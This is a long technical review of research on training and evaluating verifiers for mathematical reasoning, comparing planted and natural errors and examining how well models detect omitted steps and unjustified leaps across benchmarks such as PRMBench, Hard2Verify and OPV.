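CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code by hand. On these bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier reviewer had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The drop from 80% to 63% doesn't measure how much skill failed to carry over, because a person had already found every bug in the natural set, so those bugs were easier for the human competitors. More direct evidence of the problem is that CriticGPT, without its additional search procedure, did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. A critic for mathematics could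 similarly learn to ignore missing justifications if its training data seldom contained any.

Planting bugs still helped overall. In an automated evaluation, critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. The researchers suspect that known bugs made the contractors' rankings more consistent. Raters agreed much less about critiques when nobody had told them what was wrong with the code.

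OpenAI described its work on CriticGPT as focused on "errors that can be pointed out in one place" and left errors spread across an answer for later. McAleese and colleagues also wrote that they had not investigated bugs distributed over many lines, and that the inserted bugs were quite different from natural ones. CriticGPT is therefore good evidence that planted errors can train a useful critic for local mistakes, but it offers no evidence about failures such as never checking whether the parts of a proof fit together.

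### Training solvers to correct themselves

Poor transfer from planted to natural errors could occur because the planted errors are too local or because they differ from natural errors in some other way. An experiment in which both kinds of error are local can help separate these explanations. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, although they trained solvers rather than verifiers.

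Three small models were trained to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, errors replaced between one and four steps. Each error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models learned to produce those words and the correct step, but not the error.

To choose realistic errors for multiplication, the researchers studied the mistakes that models made after training on correct solutions, then planted similar ones, such as a forgotten carry or one wrong digit. To check the match, they took 100 natural errors from each model and drew 10,000 planted errors for the same step. The exact natural error appeared at least once in 95.3% to 99.0% of cases, depending on the model.

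In the main test, Wu and colleagues cut a solution off immediately after its first error and let the trained model continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model admitted a mistake at once, and as corrected if the next step was right. The table shows their results for planted errors and for natural errors by a model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
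|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, sudoku | Recognition | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognition | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognition | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Correction | 99% | 40% |

Training on planted errors improved accuracy on multiplication by less than five points. It added roughly ten points on sudoku for two models and nothing for the third.

Locality can't explain the difference between the two columns, because every error in the test, planted or natural, is a single wrong step, and the model never sees later steps. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to a mismatch between planted and natural errors. That is a better explanation, but it needs qualifying, since the planted multiplication errors included nearly all the natural ones. The two kinds of error differ in where they occur. The researchers chose the positions of planted errors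 at random, so many fell on steps that the model could have done correctly. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so to notice it the model has to get right what it has just got wrong. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original mistake.

The sudoku results support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Wu and colleagues chose sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, and recognition still collapsed. However, they measured how well the planted errors covered the natural ones only for multiplication, so the planted sudoku errors may have been less realistic.

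Half of the planted errors in Sudoku were unjustified leaps. The correct solutions fill a cell only when exactly one number can go there, and these moves broke that rule, for example by writing a 3 in a cell where a 2 was still possible. Such a move may turn out to be right, but nothing on the board justifies it yet. The leap fits in one step, and a computer can check for it. The published recognition rates combine these moves with plainly illegal ones, so they don't show which kind the models found harder.

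This mismatch may affect a separate critic less, because the critic judges another model's work and need not fail at the same steps. SPC's improvement on ProcessBench suggests that training on planted errors can help such a critic. Wu and colleagues studied only local errors, so their experiment doesn't show that using only local errors is harmless. When an argument is missing or a problem is misread, both the mismatch and the restriction to local errors could affect a critic.

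Having a language model write the errors doesn't necessarily make them more natural. In early experiments by Wu and colleagues, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or produced errors that looked implausible.

### Starting from a flawed first step

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, compared two types of error written by a language model. Calculation errors included changed signs and dropped terms. Reasoning errors included misapplied rules, unjustified inferences and jumps in logic. GPT-4o-mini wrote a flawed first step for each competition problem, and a small solver, Qwen3-4B, had to continue from it. The solver earned a reward only if its final answer was right.

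The researchers then tested each version of the solver on 100 ordinary problems and on 100 problems that began with a new flawed step.

| Training | Correct after a flawed first step | Correct on ordinary problems |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 20 | 31 |
| Problems without flawed steps | 19 | 41 |
| Calculation errors | 21 | 37 |
| Reasoning errors | 23 | 38 |
| Both types of error | 24 | 41 |

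Amjith and colleagues suggest that reasoning errors teach a more general skill, and the order of the scores fits that explanation. But the gap between training on reasoning errors and training on calculation errors is two problems out of 100. Each score in the middle column has a standard error of about four points, so even the difference between 24 and 19 could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the error ranges overlap.

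The reasoning errors also covered a narrow range. The prompt gave GPT-4o-mini the correct answer and required it to reach a different one. This excludes jumps in logic that lead to true conclusions, as SPC's filter also does. In the published example, the first step gives each interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. For the seven-sided polygon in the problem, the wrong formula gives 252 degrees, which is impossible because an interior angle of a regular polygon is always less than 180 degrees. A solver can catch this error by checking the formula, without looking for a missing argument.

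GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed steps for both training and testing. The scores therefore measure recovery from planted errors, and Amjith and colleagues warn that natural errors may look different.

### Transfer by type of error in 2026

A direct test would be to train a critic only on single-step edits and report its error recall separately for slips, leaps, dropped conditions and misread problems. The closest studies from 2026 each do only part of this.

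In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to put bugs into working programs and to repair them. The model earned a reward for bugs that it could repair on some attempts but not others, and nothing required the bugs to be realistic. Over time, the generated bugs became less realistic. The model kept getting better at repairing its own bugs, but its performance on realistic ones rose and then fell, most sharply on bugs that people had written or edited.

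To counter the drift, Choi and colleagues collected 900 reference bugs. They rewarded the model for generating similar bugs and included the reference bugs in its repair practice. This raised the average repair rate by 7.0 percentage points over ordinary self-play.

Their result isn't a clean comparison of planted and natural errors. Annotators planted the "human" bugs by making one to four small edits to a correct program, while two of the other sources were natural errors from models trying to write working code. On those natural errors, the reference bugs doubled the repair rate, a gain of 11 points. The study therefore shows that self-play can drift, and that a modest number of realistic examples helps prevent it. SPC also gives no reward for realism. Its generator started from natural errors and trained for only two rounds, which may have limited any drift, but Chen and colleagues didn't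 measure the drift.

The errors in Chi and Wang's logic puzzles are closer to the kind in question, since they include missing prerequisites and ignored conditions. Chi and Wang trained a process reward model on these puzzles and tested it on the natural errors in ProcessBench. Its F1 score rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Some of the training carried over to mathematics, but the final score is far below the 56.5 of a process reward model trained on human labels. The researchers break down the results by problem difficulty, not error type, so the missing prerequisites may have contributed nothing.

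Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, are the best source for a breakdown by type of error. They trained critics to judge whole proofs, then sorted the 97 faulty proofs in their test set into three groups. The figures are an eight-billion-parameter model's rejection rates for each group.

| Main fault | Share of faulty proofs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumptions | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
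| Incomplete logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
| Invented conclusions | 27.8% | 41.3% | 55.6% |

Training helped the critic catch all three faults without making it much more likely to reject sound proofs. Its reported overall accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.8%. Combined with the figures in the table, this implies that the critic accepted about 90% of the sound proofs both before and after training. Its gain therefore came from catching more faulty proofs, unlike SPC's gain on DeltaBench. Even so, the trained critic accepted more than 40% of the proofs with incomplete logic. The improvement was smaller for proofs with unjustified assumptions, but that group contains only 15 proofs, so the difference means little. No group consists of calculation slips, so it remains unclear whether gaps are harder to catch than slips.

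Most of the training proofs, including official solutions, models' rewordings of them, and models' own attempts, were not edits of the kind SPC uses. But Yang and colleagues also used a method that resembles a single-step edit, in which they removed key steps from a correct proof and asked a model to fill them in. The model was trying to complete the proof correctly, so any mistakes were natural errors in an otherwise sound argument. The researchers found that these proofs contained subtle omissions and unjustified transitions, which were harder to notice than the faults in proofs written from scratch. These proofs make up nearly a quarter of the faulty training examples.

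The study doesn't isolate their effect. When Yang and colleagues stopped varying the methods for producing proofs, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.9%, but the change also removed two thirds of the training data.

The researchers' selection rule may have excluded some of the most useful gaps. Three language models gave each proof five verdicts in total, and the researchers kept only proofs on which all five agreed. A proof with a subtle omission that only some of the judges noticed would not have entered the training set. If all of them missed the omission, the proof could have entered with the label "correct", although human checks on samples of the data limited how often this happened.

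## Planting gaps by deleting or rewriting several steps

Yang and colleagues went beyond single-step edits when they removed key steps from proofs and asked a model to fill them in. Someone planting errors can also rewrite several steps together or change the question. These edits can produce versions A and C of the rectangle solution. To produce version D, they only need to put a correct solution to a problem about area 20 under the question about perimeter 20.

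It is harder to determine whether such edits are useful for training and testing verifiers, because editing can leave traces that natural failures lack, and an editor may remove something different from what models omit on their own.

### Missing prerequisites in PRMBench

To build PRMBench, Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce errors into them, using a separate prompt for each of eight error classes. They print one prompt in full, for redundancy, and it allows GPT-4o to "modify the question, adjust one or more steps, or introduce additional steps". GPT-4o returns the new question and solution, a list of the steps it changed, a list of the steps that are now wrong, and an explanation.

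One of the classes, missing prerequisites, covers reasoning that lacks a premise, assumption or condition it needs. The solutions in its 756 test items average 12.7 steps, of which 2.5 are faulty, so these are usually not single-step edits.

In the published example, the original problem asks for all x with |x − 3| = 5, and the solution correctly finds 8 and −2. GPT-4o changed the equation to (√(x − 3))² = 5 and added an opening step saying that this is a special form of |x − 3| = 5. It left the other five steps unchanged. But the square root exists only if x is at least 3, so −2 is no longer a solution. The solution omits this condition, but its steps don't contradict each other, so a verifier has to go back to the problem to find the fault. This makes the example a better imitation of a dropped condition than any single replacement in the rectangle solution.

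The prompt doesn't mention deleting steps, and it requires GPT-4o to have changed every step labelled wrong. If someone deletes steps 2 and 3 from the rectangle solution, the label would naturally go on step 4, but the rule forbids this because step 4 is unchanged. The rule also excludes changing only the question. If the prompt for missing prerequisites has the same rules, which seems likely, that class mainly tests written steps that ignore a condition and contains few cases where an argument is absent.

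### What the PRMBench scores show

The benchmark's score is the average of two F1 scores:

PRMScore = ½ × (F1 for sound steps + F1 for faulty steps)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For faulty steps, recall is the error recall defined earlier, and precision is the share of flagged steps that are faulty. Scores in the fifties are poor, because a verifier that accepted every step would score about 45 on missing prerequisites. It would do well on the many sound steps and get zero for the faulty ones.

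The table compares five classes. The first column of figures shows the average across 14 process reward models, and the next two show figures for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the strongest of them overall.

| Planted error | Average score | Qwen 72B score | Qwen 72B error recall | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim stated confidently | 64.2 | 78.6 | 64.1% | 86.1 |
| Factual error | 61.5 | 73.7 | 50.6% | 84.8 |
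| Missing prerequisite | 54.4 | 60.3 | 24.1% | 81.6 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 22.8% | 81.7 |
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 5.4% | 80.2 |

The Qwen model caught nearly two thirds of the confident false claims but less than a quarter of the steps with missing prerequisites. It accepted about 94% of the sound steps in both classes, so the difference isn't due to it being stricter in one class. The human scores differ much less between classes, but they rest on only 50 items per class.

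Some of the gap may come from how GPT-4o planted the errors. In the published example of a confident false claim, the solution gives the correct value of 1,250 dollars as the final answer, followed by a claim that the value should have been 12,500. A verifier can catch that by comparing two lines. Confident false claims also come later, first appearing at step 11.4 on average, against step 6.2 for missing prerequisites, and Song and colleagues found that process reward models tend to do better on later errors. But position can't fully explain the gap, because the commercial general-purpose models were about equally accurate at every position and still averaged only 61.6 on missing prerequisites, against 70.7 on confident false claims.

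The redundancy scores depend heavily on the labelling rule. A redundant step can be true and well supported, so a model trained to judge correctness can be expected to accept it. Similarly, a low score on missing prerequisites may partly reflect verifiers that learned a more lenient standard of completeness than the labelling rule applies.

The labels are also imperfect. Five volunteers checked 10% of the items and judged just over 92% of the modifications correct. For two of the 14 process reward models, the published tables give conflicting scores on some classes. Using the lower scores would reduce the average to 50.9 on missing prerequisites and 56.8 on factual errors, without changing their order. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence of which errors are relatively hard than of what current verifiers can do.

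### Learning to find deleted steps

*PRMBench* mostly adds or rewrites text, whereas *Mind the Gap* creates its gaps entirely by deletion. The researchers took solutions with at least six steps from a large collection of machine-generated problems and solutions. They removed one or two steps from solutions of up to ten steps, and one to three from longer ones. They always kept the last step, but could remove the first. They left a fifth of the solutions intact so that the model would also learn to recognise complete ones. This produced 588,000 training examples and another 10,000 for testing.

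They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, CoT-Bridge, on these examples. It reads the problem and the numbered steps, names each pair of steps with something missing between them, and writes the missing text. If it finds no gap, it says so. On the held-out solutions, it located 78.4% of the gaps, and 78.0% of the places it named were real deletions. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model ten times the size, with no such training, managed only about 34% on both measures. (The study also reports a "redundancy" rate of 1.6% for CoT-Bridge, but by its own definition this is the share of named places that are wrong, which should be 22%.)

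A small model can therefore learn to locate planted omissions, a skill that single-step edits would have trouble teaching. But the test gaps came from the same collection and deletion procedure as the training gaps, and deleting steps can leave later ones referring to things the solution never introduced. Without step 1 of the rectangle solution, step 2 refers to a(10 − a), but nothing has defined a or explained the 10. A model can learn to spot undefined symbols like these without judging whether the argument is complete.

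A solver that skips an argument usually covers the gap with a sentence that reads smoothly. In one failure that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe, the model called its unsupported claim a fundamental result and carried on. *Mind the Gap* doesn't measure how accurately CoT-Bridge finds gaps of this kind.

### What repairing the training data improves

CoT-Bridge's main purpose was to repair solutions used to train other models. The researchers used it to add steps to solutions in two existing collections, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, and trained solvers on the result. Llama 3.1 8B trained on NuminaMath gained the most, with its average accuracy over six test sets rising by 5.87 points, from 43.87% to 49.74%. Almost half of that gain comes from one test set with only 40 problems, on which accuracy rose from 20.0% to 35.6%.

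As a control, the researchers trained a second model to write a missing step at a given place, then gave it randomly chosen places. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the three settings with complete published averages.

| Solver and training data | No inserted steps | Steps at random places | Steps at detected gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.87 | 53.51 | 56.26 |
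| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.55 | 44.37 | 45.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09 | 33.06 | 34.44 |

Inserting steps at detected gaps worked better each time, so the location matters. But the large Qwen2.5 model, which had found only a third of the planted gaps, also raised Llama's accuracy by about 4.5 points when it repaired NuminaMath. Its repairs to MetaMathQA lowered Llama's accuracy by 2 points. The gain in accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how well a model detects gaps.

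These tests don't measure how well the trained models verify, because they all ask a model to solve problems. More intermediate text gives a solver more to imitate, whether or not the original argument was faulty. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B briefly on MetaMathQA solutions. After training on intact solutions, it solved 67.6% of grade-school problems. With one, two or three intermediate steps removed from each solution, it solved 62.8%, 60.4% and 39.8%, respectively. A teacher might accept many of the shortened solutions as complete for a competent reader, even though a model learns less from them.

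### Deletions that remove nothing needed

Deleting a step does not always leave a gap in the argument, because the argument may not have needed that step. In one of the original solutions that Song and colleagues reproduce, the eighth step only restates which expression the problem asks for. Deleting it would not harm the argument, but the procedure in *Mind the Gap* would record a gap there.

CoT-Bridge may have learned this broad idea of a gap. It inserted about 1.6 million passages into the 859,000 NuminaMath solutions, or nearly two per solution. About 43% of them came at the beginning of a solution, where the researchers associate insertions with clarifying the problem and planning the solution. A solution can be valid without stating a plan. If a verifier treated each of these places as an error, it would probably reject a large share of this widely used collection.

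One way to tell harmful deletions from harmless ones is to try to fill them in. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that written proofs normally leave out trivial algebra and elementary deductions. Its method therefore tries to expand each step into a more detailed derivation with the same line of reasoning and the same conclusion. If it can't find a valid one, it treats the step as suspect.

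This test would discard planted gaps that any competent reader could fill. It might also discard version A, because a strong model can easily explain why 24 is the largest area once the square is excluded. So which deletions count as errors still depends on the choice of reader, as the function V does.

The opposite labelling error can also occur, because solutions that the researchers treat as complete may already have gaps. *ProofGap* (2026), which draws on 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis and their reference solutions, points out that such arguments often depend on unstated conditions, for example that a denominator is not zero or that a series converges. If a detector finds such a gap in a supposedly intact solution, the scoring in *Mind the Gap* counts it as a false alarm. Training on such solutions would teach the detector to ignore these gaps.

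### Gaps with a known filling

The steps around a deleted step were written to fit it, so the gap is easier to fill than one left by a model that had no argument. An experiment in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) shows how much the surrounding text can help. When Madiraju deleted an intermediate value from a worked solution to a grade-school problem, a small model still reached the correct final answer 42% of the time if the value came early, 78% if it came in the middle, and 98% if it came late. When the value was wrong instead of missing, the figures were 19%, 23% and 35%. The test covered only one model and easy problems.

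The gap in the proof about groups with 396 elements differs because no line before or after the count supplies the missing argument about overlaps. An editor could imitate this gap by deleting the whole passage about overlaps from a correct proof, but a rule that removes one to three steps at random will rarely do so.

Filling a gap also takes different skills from noticing it. In *ProofGrid*, a set of formal logic tests from *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) remove a stretch of random length from a proof, mark the place, and ask a model to restore it. A program then checks the repaired proof. This measures whether the model can supply the missing reasoning once it knows where to look. A verifier has no such mark, so it may accept a gap that it could have filled. It may also notice a gap that it could not fill.

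### Verifiers and deleted steps

Without special training, models often accept solutions with deleted steps. Madiraju gave four open models worked solutions to 150 grade-school problems and asked whether the answer followed. Some solutions were intact, some lacked a required calculation, and some contained an invented supporting fact. The table shows how often each model called a solution invalid.

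| Model | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The largest model rejected 44 of the solutions with an invented fact but only seven of those with a deleted step, compared with three of the intact ones. Madiraju suggests that noticing a sentence that doesn't belong is a local task, whereas noticing a missing one requires reconstructing the intended argument.

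Accepting these solutions is defensible, as Madiraju also says. The question was whether the answer follows, and a reader can often infer a missing calculation from the next line. The models seldom reacted to deletions, but this doesn't show that they would accept an invalid argument. It would help to repeat the test with an instruction to require every necessary step, and with arithmetic errors for comparison.

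The same ambiguity affects a check on a process reward model. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) took solutions that the model had classed as correct, removed 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps at random, and scored them again. The average scores were 0.89, 0.86 and 0.81. The researchers wanted to compare solutions written with and without a programming tool, so they took this as a sign that the scores were stable. Such a high score with a fifth of the steps gone is worrying for someone who needs a verifier to notice omissions, unless most of the removed steps were unnecessary. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues warn that process reward models may miss shortcuts because they lack a view of the whole solution.

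Language models struggle to detect missing text even when they can see the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes, along with a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, and asked which lines were missing. The best model's F1 score averaged 71.2. When the researchers inserted lines into poems instead, three models found them almost perfectly. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because the attention mechanism works by relating parts of a text to each other, and a deleted line leaves nothing to relate to.

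These models were from 2025 or earlier, and they were comparing texts, not following an argument. But a verifier usually has a harder job, because it has no original to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, adds that markers can't help an evaluator, since placing them requires knowing where the gaps are. In that study, an automatic search for better instructions produced a more practical remedy, which is to list what the text should contain and look for each item. For version B, a verifier could list the eight allowed values of a and check that the solution covers each one. For a difficult proof, making the list takes much of the understanding needed to write the proof.

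Older evaluation methods avoided this difficulty by using a reference solution. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, included "missing step" among their nine types of error and created test cases by altering correct solutions, in some cases by removing a step. Their measure compares each reference step rᵢ with every step hⱼ of the solution, using the cosine similarity of numerical representations of the text:

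missing-step score = the smallest value, over all i, of ½ × (1 + the largest cos(rᵢ, hⱼ) over all j)

The score is low if some reference step has no close counterpart in the solution being scored. This works well if the solution follows the same route as the reference. But if the reference is the five-step rectangle solution, an answer that correctly lists all eight cases may score badly, because it contains nothing like the formula in step 2. The measure detects a difference from one particular solution, which may or may not be an omission.

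### Editing the problem instead of the solution

Changing only the question, for example by adding "and is not a square" to the rectangle problem, keeps the solution's steps consistent with each other. But the natural step to label is then an unchanged one, which the rule in the PRMBench prompt would not allow.

A changed question can also make it unclear whether the solver has done anything wrong. In Madiraju's main experiment, the question contains a claim that the rest of the problem doesn't support. In one version, the claim is that a man called Jones was born in Ohio, and the question asks for a total in dollars. The model answers that the problem has no financial information. In another, the claim is that Jones sells each item for $3, and the same model multiplies 14 by 3 and answers $42. Across four models, usable claims like this price made a model 8 to 30 percentage points less likely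 to call the question unanswerable.

This has a weakness as a test of unverified assumptions. The writer of a question can normally set a price in it, which makes $42 the correct answer. Madiraju accepts this reading and concludes only that models check less when they have something to calculate with. A verifier trained to mark the $42 as an error would learn to reject conditions that belong to the problem. Tightening the question, as in the rectangle example, avoids this because the new condition is binding and the old solution violates it.

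Both *PRMBench* and Madiraju's experiment use edited questions only for testing. Song and colleagues propose training verifiers on data made with their method but did not do so. A solution written for the old question never mentions the added condition, so a verifier trained on such data could learn to look for missing conditions. It could then miss cases where a model states the changed condition and still answers wrongly, as Qwen3-32B often did on altered puzzles. To imitate that failure, an editor would also have to write the condition into the solution and make the later steps ignore it.

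## How verifiers handle natural omissions and leaps

When a model leaves a gap while trying to solve a problem, nobody knows in advance what is missing or where, as they would with a planted gap, so an expert has to find it by reading the solution line by line. Pandit and colleagues commissioned such readings for Hard2Verify. They collected 200 unedited solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems published between July 2024 and July 2025, drawn from ten olympiads and similar competitions. The annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as faulty.

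### How Hard2Verify labels a gap

A step passes only if everything in it follows from the problem and earlier correct steps. If it uses a theorem, the annotator must confirm that the theorem's conditions hold. If it says that a second case works like the first, the annotator must check that the argument applies to the second case before accepting the step. A missing case counts against the step that states the result, or against the last step if the whole proof omits the case.

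On this test, any step that builds on a faulty step also counts as faulty, even if its own reasoning is fine. The published scores imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error, so a faulty solution has about five faulty steps on average, and many of these may be faulty only because they build on an earlier one. Error recall therefore doesn't measure the share of separate mistakes that a verifier finds. It also doesn't show how many gaps a verifier finds, because Pandit and colleagues don't sort the errors by type.

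Their main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of recall on sound items and error recall. GPT-5 accepted 78.57% of the sound solutions and named the exact first error in 62.66% of the faulty ones, so its score for finding the first error is

2 × 78.57 × 62.66 ÷ (78.57 + 62.66) = 69.7.

The table gives recall on single steps, in percent, and the balanced F1 for finding the first error.

| Verifier | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps caught | First-error score |
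|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 39.3 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97.0 | 36.5 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 2.5 |

Llama 3.3 70B, which accepts nearly every step, found the first error in only two of the 158 faulty solutions, although it scored 58.0 on ProcessBench. Asking the models to judge every step, and taking the first step they rejected as the answer, raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered the scores of several weaker models.

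The process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, also flags errors in sound solutions. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the solutions to choose the score below which a step counts as faulty, and the published percentages fit a test on the other 100, of which 18 were sound. The model accepted only ten of those 18 and found the first error in 23 of the 82 faulty solutions. Its score of 37.3 therefore reflects false alarms as well as missed errors, and one of the two rates it combines is based on only 18 solutions.

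The same model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. Omissions alone can't explain the drop, because the problems, solutions and labels all differ. The problems are harder, and 78.5% of them are open-ended, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Much stronger models wrote the solutions, and the labels are stricter about missing support.

### Two gaps that a critic accepted

Pandit and colleagues looked at several olympiad solutions on which Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, disagreed with the annotators. They found that the model repeatedly accepted partial or poorly justified claims, and they describe two examples.

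In the first case, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held for a single input and then treated it as true for every input. The annotators objected that the coefficients of the two sides need not match. For example, x² and 2x − 1 are equal only at x = 1, and their coefficients differ. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation.

The second example comes from a problem about rounding. Let ⌊x⌋ mean x rounded down to a whole number. For which real numbers α is

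⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

a multiple of n for every positive whole number n? The answer is the even integers. To rule out everything else, write α = m + β, where m is a whole number and β is at least 0 and less than 1. Trying n = 2 and n = 3 leaves two possibilities for any α that is not an even integer:

- m is odd and 2/3 ≤ β < 1
- m is even and 0 < β < 1/3

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as if only the first possibility existed. The annotators marked the step as incomplete and found its use of a theorem about evenly spread sequences too vague. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step.

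The conclusion is true, and the missing case has a short proof. Let n be the first whole number for which nβ is at least 1. Earlier multiples of β round down to 0 and nβ rounds down to 1, so the sum is m × n(n + 1)/2 + 1. Since m is even, m × n(n + 1)/2 is a multiple of n, and the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n.

In both examples the solution proves less than it claims, and a verifier could notice this by comparing the claim with its support. An editor could introduce either fault by replacing a single step if that step had originally proved the general claim or listed both possibilities.

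### OPV and the tolerance for small gaps

Some verifiers learn from natural errors instead of planted ones. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 expert-labelled solutions. The solutions came from reasoning models, whose long working includes abandoned attempts and repeated calculations. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, first condensed each solution into a short series of steps. The verifier reads the problem and the condensed solution, explains its judgement, and names the first faulty step or accepts the whole solution.

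The experts labelled only the first faulty step. They ignored flaws before the first definite error if two or three sentences would repair them. Three experts read each solution, which counted as sound only if all three agreed and as faulty only if at least two found an error within two steps of each other. Wu and colleagues allowed this margin because some errors spread over several steps and can't be assigned to just one.

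The training reward allows a similar margin for locating the error. The verifier gets −1 if it is wrong about whether the solution contains an error. If it correctly reports an error, it gets λᵈ, where d is the number of steps between its answer and the labelled step, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, for example, the exact step earns 1, a neighbouring step 0.5, and one two steps away 0.25. This partial credit suits gaps because different graders can reasonably place the same gap at different steps.

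Without seeing reference answers, the trained verifier correctly judged whether a solution contained an error in 83.1% of about 2,200 held-out solutions, compared with 69.4% for the model it started from. Its accuracy was 71.9% when a judgment on a faulty solution counted as correct only if it named the exact step with the error. Its F1 score for detecting errors was also 83.1, compared with 76.3 for the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview, but this F1 combines precision and recall on sound solutions, so it isn't comparable with the Hard2Verify scores.

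These results also help explain the fall from 78.3 to 37.3. On the same held-out solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 55.1% on the exact-step measure, compared with about 51% for accepting every solution. The labels forgave small gaps, so strict labelling can't be the only reason this model does badly on solutions by reasoning models. However, the experts mostly labelled solutions on which earlier versions of OPV had given inconsistent verdicts, so the test solutions may be unusually hard to judge.

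OPV's scores don't separate gaps from other errors. The closest available breakdown comes from running OPV on 674,000 solutions in a public training collection whose makers had checked only the final answers. OPV flagged 53,700 solutions. Experts examined 50 of these and confirmed a fault in 44. In 19 of the 50, the solution had changed the problem or added a false condition. A verifier trained on natural errors can therefore catch misread problems and false assumptions that an answer check misses. These counts cover only flagged solutions, so they don't show how many such faults OPV missed.

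Condensing solutions before verification can introduce omissions. Two of the 50 flagged solutions were correct, but their summaries had left out part of the argument. Condensing could also hide an omission that was in the original solution. The published instructions require a result with no logical gaps but forbid adding anything new, and a model that gives too much weight to the first requirement could fill a gap before the solution reaches the verifier.

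### DeepSeekMath-V2 and scores for whole proofs

A label for the whole proof avoids the question of which step an omission belongs to. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score proofs that a DeepSeek model had written for olympiad-style problems:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step clearly justified
- 0.5 for a proof that is broadly correct but omits some details or contains minor errors
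- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or severe omissions, or one that doesn't address the problem

Citing a paper doesn't replace a proof. If the solution relies on an outside result without proving it, it can't score 1.

The verifier writes an analysis and then a score s′. At first its reward depended on how close s′ was to the expert's score s:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

This rewards the right score even when the reason is wrong. Suppose an expert gives version A of the rectangle solution 0 because it skips the whole argument about areas. A verifier that also gives 0, but claims that 4 × 6 is not 24, earns the full reward without identifying the omission.

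Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the faults reported in an analysis exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. The same model supplied the ratings for training and for this comparison, so human experts might see a smaller improvement.

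In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and further checks tested the faults it reported. If no attempt found a genuine fault, the proof received a label of 1. If every attempt missed an omission, the next verifier would therefore have been trained to treat the proof as complete. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

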